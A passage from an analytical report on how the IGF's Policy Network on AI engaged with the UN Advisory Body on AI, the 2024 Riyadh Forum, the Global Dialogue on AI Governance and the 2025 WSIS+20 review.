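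The Body also did not answer Barraclough's question about who pays for oversight. It agreed that civil society and scientists were needed "to keep governments and private companies honest". But its fund would pay for computing, data, testing tools and local AI projects, and it proposed no support for organisations that investigate companies or governments.

The adopted requests are weak evidence that the Forum influenced the Body. The interim report already contained the comparison with the climate panel and the idea of sharing computing power across borders, and many other people had proposed both. On some points, the Body probably influenced the Forum. PNAI's support for shared computing, data-labelling standards and joint doctoral programmes closely follows the Body's published sample questions. The final report contains none of the proposals that would have been easiest to trace to PNAI,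 such as the levies, the denylist and the recall of models.

Changes between the two reports are more useful evidence. The Body says respondents asked for more work on data governance, and the final report devotes a recommendation to it. PNAI had asked for a shared data space and interoperable data governance, but governments, companies and academics had also commented on the subject.

The other relevant change is that the final report mentions the Forum, which the interim report did not. PNAI asked for a stronger Forum in a submission between the two reports, and this may have contributed to the change. But the Body added the UNESCO and UNCTAD meetings to the same list as the Forum, which suggests it was surveying UN events in general. It also thanked staff of UN agencies and the Secretariat for their advice on what the UN could do about AI. The Secretariat includes the department that administers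 the Forum, so the suggestion to mention the Forum could just as well have come from inside the UN.

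## Riyadh, December 2024, and the Forum's place in the new UN arrangements

### The Policy Network's session

When the Forum opened in Riyadh on 15 December 2024, participants could still discuss how governments might carry out the Body's final report. One member of the Body, Jimena Viveros of Mexico, spoke in PNAI's main session on 17 December. She ran the company IQuilibriumAI and sat on an international commission on military uses of AI. The other panellists attending in person were Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, and senior officials from Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. Anita Gurumurthy of the Indian organisation IT for Change and Meena Lysko, a South African consultant, joined online.

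The session was about PNAI's own report for 2024. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Main Session* (2024), the moderator, Sorina Teleanu of DiploFoundation, recommends the Body's report to the audience as "another excellent report". According to the official captions, the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Governance We Want* (2024), Viveros mentioned the Body's report once, for its title. No speaker discussed any of the Body's seven recommendations.

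The Body had postponed the question of whether AI needs an international institution that can enforce rules, but Viveros addressed it. She argued that existing systems for reporting and monitoring AI relied on voluntary cooperation, which she called ineffective. Her example was the OECD's monitoring of AI incidents, which she said depended on self-reporting and lacked transparency and accuracy. She wanted a central authority with enforcement powers and said a binding treaty was "the only way" to avoid a patchwork of incompatible rules.

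The Body had settled for voluntary incident reporting by states. Viveros's speech shows that at least one member wanted stronger enforcement than the majority had agreed to recommend.

She also wanted PNAI to go further on liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm. PNAI had deliberately left criminal responsibility out of its report, but she thought it was a useful deterrent. She wanted to add state responsibility too, and suggested a general rule that anyone who uses a technology without being able to fully control its effects accepts responsibility for what happens. Gurumurthy wanted liability to cover operators as well as producers. For instance, a government that runs its welfare system with AI decides where and how to use it, and should bear some of the cost if the AI harms people.

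The panellists agreed less on interoperability, which in this debate meant making both systems and national rules work together. Benifei wanted common standards and definitions, even if countries kept different laws. Mutaz Ghuni, the Saudi official, said investors often asked whether a company that complied with the law in one country would also comply in Saudi Arabia. Gurumurthy warned that interoperability could let the largest firms exploit creators' work, and that policymakers should ask who benefits from openness before promoting it.

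The speeches left 19 minutes for questions and answers. Riyadh Najm, who worked in media and communications, asked how anyone could govern AI without first defining it. He also doubted that governments could agree on an AI treaty when they had failed for about 20 years to agree on one for the internet. Benifei replied that legislators should define the applications they want to regulate and keep the definition to a minimum. Nobody answered Najm's doubts about a treaty. Viveros had already conceded that one would be hard to achieve, but she did not explain how to persuade reluctant states. According to Digital Watch's summary, the panel debated whether a global regime was feasible, but the transcript contains little more than Najm's question.

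In *Policy Network on AI (PNAI) Session for IGF 2024* (2024), PNAI's rapporteurs also made the session sound more united than it was. They listed binding treaties among the points it had stressed, although only Viveros had called for one. Their final calls to action do not mention a treaty. The rapporteurs asked instead for common standards and definitions, AI that benefits all parts of society, and more training.

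### What the network proposed in 2024

Between April and the autumn of 2024, four groups of volunteers had written PNAI's report on liability, the environment, interoperability and labour. In *The AI Governance We Want*, Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024) argued that liability can keep up with AI better than audits can, because auditors check for types of harm specified in advance, while liability law can also respond to harm that nobody foresaw. They proposed a global task force to develop common principles, partly to stop companies from moving to countries with lenient rules. They did not recommend a particular system of liability, and they acknowledged that so many companies contribute data, models and applications to an AI product that it is hard to find the fault that caused the harm and decide who should pay.

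The group on the environment thought the debate focused too narrowly on energy efficiency. It wanted standard measures of the environmental impact of generative AI at every stage, from computer hardware to the finished service. The group on interoperability proposed secure test environments in which developers could simulate how a system would perform under different countries' rules before releasing it. The group on labour wanted employers to involve workers in designing the AI systems they would use, and to set up committees with equal numbers from staff and management to oversee those systems.

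These proposals are more cautious than PNAI's submission to the Body in March. The summary recommendations include no red lines, recalls, denylist or levies on AI companies. The liability chapter cites the Body's September 2024 report but links to the interim report.

PNAI's request about the Forum became more specific. In March it had asked the UN to strengthen the Forum process. It now wanted the Forum to be a place to discuss, with the UN agencies that work on AI, how governments were implementing and monitoring the Global Digital Compact.

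### The Riyadh Messages

The Forum's secretariat compiles its annual messages from takeaways that session organisers choose, and publishes a draft for comment. The Riyadh Messages, in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Annual Meeting Summary Report* (2024), include nine on governing AI. They call for AI that respects human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, and for accountability from a system's development through its use.

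Several of these messages balance one aim against another. Governance should prevent fragmented regulation, because AI crosses borders, but countries should not copy international approaches without adapting them. Too much regulation could hold back AI's benefits, but nobody should compromise on ethics, bias or privacy. Almost anyone could agree with these statements, and they would give a government little guidance on what to do. One message says the community must go beyond principles and tackle specific risks, but it does not name any.

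The Riyadh Messages on governing AI do not mention the Body, the scientific panel or the policy dialogue. Elsewhere, the Messages describe the Forum as a "pivotal agenda-setting platform" where people often discuss issues such as AI before governments negotiate on them. They also call for the UN to implement the Compact through existing structures, including the Forum, to avoid fragmentation.

The more than 90 members of parliament at the meeting, from over 35 countries, made a more direct political request in a separate statement. They called on parliaments to press governments for consensus among UN member states on an international framework for AI. They also asked parliaments to support the Forum and seek more money for it.

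IISD quotes Li Junhua, the head of the UN department that administers the Forum, as saying that the Messages "reflect the collective wisdom of this forum". They are better evidence of what session organisers wanted to highlight than of what participants as a whole thought. Governments accounted for 48 per cent of participants, up from 16 per cent in Kyoto, while civil society fell from 24 to 11 per cent. The host country probably explains part of the change, since 52 per cent of those who joined by video link were in Saudi Arabia.

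### From the Compact to the first Global Dialogue

Two of the Body's recommendations, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, overlapped with the work of the Forum or its network. Member states committed themselves to both in the Compact. In his message to the Riyadh opening, Guterres said the Compact also recognised the Forum as "the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing Internet governance issues". This recognition is valuable, but it concerns internet governance, and the Compact provided for AI governance separately.

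Early in 2025 the UN consulted on how the panel and the dialogue should work. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) included its answers in an annex to its *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025). It wanted an open call for nominations to the panel, an independent committee to assess them, and public minutes. Scientists and researchers would have the most weight, but members would also come from civil society, government, industry and the judiciary. Members would serve three-year terms, with about a third replaced each year.

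PNAI's main request on the dialogue was for the UN to integrate it with existing multistakeholder bodies, "particularly the Internet Governance Forum", to avoid duplication. The dialogue and the Forum could meet together once a year. Anyone could propose topics and sessions, as at the Forum. The panel's reports would be the basis for discussion, and the results would go back to the panel for further research.

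The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, within the range the Body had suggested, and publishes an annual report that draws on existing research. The Dialogue meets once a year, half as often as the Body had proposed, and is open to governments and other stakeholders, as PNAI had wanted. PNAI had also wanted the Dialogue's meetings to coincide with the Forum, but the Assembly linked them to high-level UN conferences in Geneva and New York.

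The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to IISD (2026), the panel presented its first report there and warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Secretary-General Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as the priorities. PNAI had wanted red lines, and the Body had mostly put them off. Many others had also asked for them, and nothing links Guterres's choice to PNAI.

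Two other meetings took place in Geneva that week. The AI for Good summit, organised by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) on 7–10 July, showed practical uses of AI. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum, on 6–10 July, dealt with digital development more broadly. The Internet Governance Forum also came out of that summit, but the WSIS Forum is a separate meeting, run by the ITU with UNESCO and two other UN bodies. In its final report, the Body had listed both AI for Good and the Internet Governance Forum as meetings that could support the dialogue. The first dialogue took place next door to AI for Good rather than the Internet Governance Forum. IISD's short account of the week does not mention the Internet Governance Forum.

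Several civil society coalitions, including the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, jointly summarised the Dialogue's discussions, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI*. Stakeholders could therefore contribute to the UN's work on AI without going through the Internet Governance Forum. That weakens any claim that the Forum is indispensable, although it does not show how many smaller organisations could take part.

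### The argument over the Forum's role

PNAI spent much of 2025 developing its case that the Forum should be a main channel for open discussion of AI. It held a webinar on 3 June and a session on 25 June at the Forum's next annual meeting, in Lillestrøm, Norway, and ran an online survey until September. In its policy brief that November, it proposed to become a permanent AI track within the Forum, with reliable resources and year-round work. It would gather views from the Forum's national, regional and youth initiatives (175 in 2024) and coordinate the Forum's scattered work on AI. Governments could also use it to test early ideas before turning them into international rules. PNAI also wanted the Forum to seek formal liaison or observer roles with the G7, the G20 and the OECD.

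The main argument of the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) is that the Forum reaches people whom intergovernmental meetings miss. *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance* (Nisar, Zunair and colleagues, 2025) reports that panellists in Lillestrøm named visas, funding and language as barriers for participants from the Global South. A participant in the webinar summarised in PNAI's *IGF in the Global AI Dialogue* (2025) pointed out that many AI frameworks were being written without the people most affected by AI's harms. Local forums could collect these people's views at home and pass them on.

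This is a good argument for the local forums but a weaker one for the annual meeting, which has the same barriers, as the visa problems in Kyoto had shown. More than 7,000 people attended the Riyadh meeting in person, including 128 from developing countries whose travel the UN paid for. Only 11 per cent of participants came from Africa and 2 per cent from Latin America and the Caribbean.

PNAI's second argument is that using the existing Forum avoids duplication. But participants in the webinar warned that PNAI would also have to avoid duplicating others' work. It wants to be the "central coordinator hub" for AI within the Forum without becoming a layer of bureaucracy, which would be difficult for a volunteer network with no budget to carry out its proposals. PNAI gathered much of its evidence through its own meetings and the Forum's mailing lists, so it was likely to find strong support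 for a larger role.

One argument for a separate dialogue is that the Forum has no procedure for reaching agreements, and only governments can sign a treaty or commit their countries to common rules. The Body's main concern had been the countries left out of the leading AI initiatives, and a meeting with a mandate from the General Assembly offers them a formal place that an open conference does not. Some governments may also be unwilling to discuss national policy on equal terms with companies and campaigners. Delegations still disagreed about governance models and sovereignty at the end of the UN's review of WSIS in December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*.

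Supporters of the Forum can reply that the Dialogue does much the same as the Forum. The Dialogue is meant for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, and stakeholders can attend. If states need a place to negotiate binding rules, as Viveros argued in Riyadh, a yearly discussion does not provide one. The Forum can also attract governments. Its Riyadh meeting drew people from 144 countries, and nearly half of the participants worked for governments.

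That last point is weaker than it looks, because 144 is the number of countries participants came from, not the number of governments represented. The Dialogue also has two advantages over the Forum: a mandate specific to AI and a yearly scientific report to respond to. These are good reasons for states to have their own meeting, but they do not explain why it should have no formal link to the Forum.

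In its 2025 brief, PNAI described the Forum as "complementary" to governments' own talks and said the Forum could supply the Dialogue and the scientific panel with views from underrepresented regions. PNAI also suggested that the Forum's outcomes should help to shape resolutions at high-level AI summits, but liaison and observer roles would only allow the Forum to present its views, without obliging anyone at the Dialogue to read or answer them. Requiring the Dialogue's organisers to publish a response would be a modest way to give those views more effect, and states would keep control of any decisions.

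### The Forum after the 2025 review

The General Assembly completed its twenty-year review of WSIS on 17 December 2025. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* notes that states adopted the outcome, resolution 80/173, by consensus. The resolution made the Forum permanent, so it no longer has to prepare for the possible end of its mandate. Many speakers welcomed the permanent status, according to Digital Watch's *Morning session*.

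The Assembly also asked the Forum, as CADE reports, to involve more governments and more people from developing countries, and to do more work between annual meetings, when PNAI already does most of its work. It called for a stronger secretariat and asked the Secretary-General to propose a way to fund the Forum sustainably. Funding has been a weakness of the Forum, and a permanent mandate does not guarantee it, because host countries pay most of the cost of the annual meetings and the secretariat relies on donations to a trust fund.

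The RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet states, says the resolution's section on AI favours shared models and data, training for specialists, and support for developing countries and smaller businesses. PNAI had commented on an early draft in the autumn and offered to serve as a hub for research and training on AI. The United States objected to parts of the resolution, including what it called "divisive social themes" such as climate change and diversity.

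The Forum and the Global Dialogue now belong to separate UN processes, the Forum to WSIS and the Dialogue to the Compact. The Assembly asked the UN Group on the Information Society, a group of UN agencies whose secretariat is the ITU, to draft a joint road map for the two processes. In the text that the ITU quotes, the Assembly asks for a plan that "avoids duplication" and makes good use of resources, to be presented to a UN commission in 2026. The quoted text does not mention AI, but the road map would be an obvious place to define how the Forum's discussions should reach the Dialogue.

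PNAI's position is less secure than the Forum's. Its mandate lasts one year at a time, and the future topics discussed in its 2025 brief depended on the Forum renewing that mandate. For 2026, PNAI proposed a trial in which two members from each region would help bring in more local participants. It also considered forming a joint group with another part of the Forum on how AI interacts with technologies such as quantum computing. Members suggested further work on education, health, cybersecurity and the environment, but PNAI described these only as ideas for discussion.
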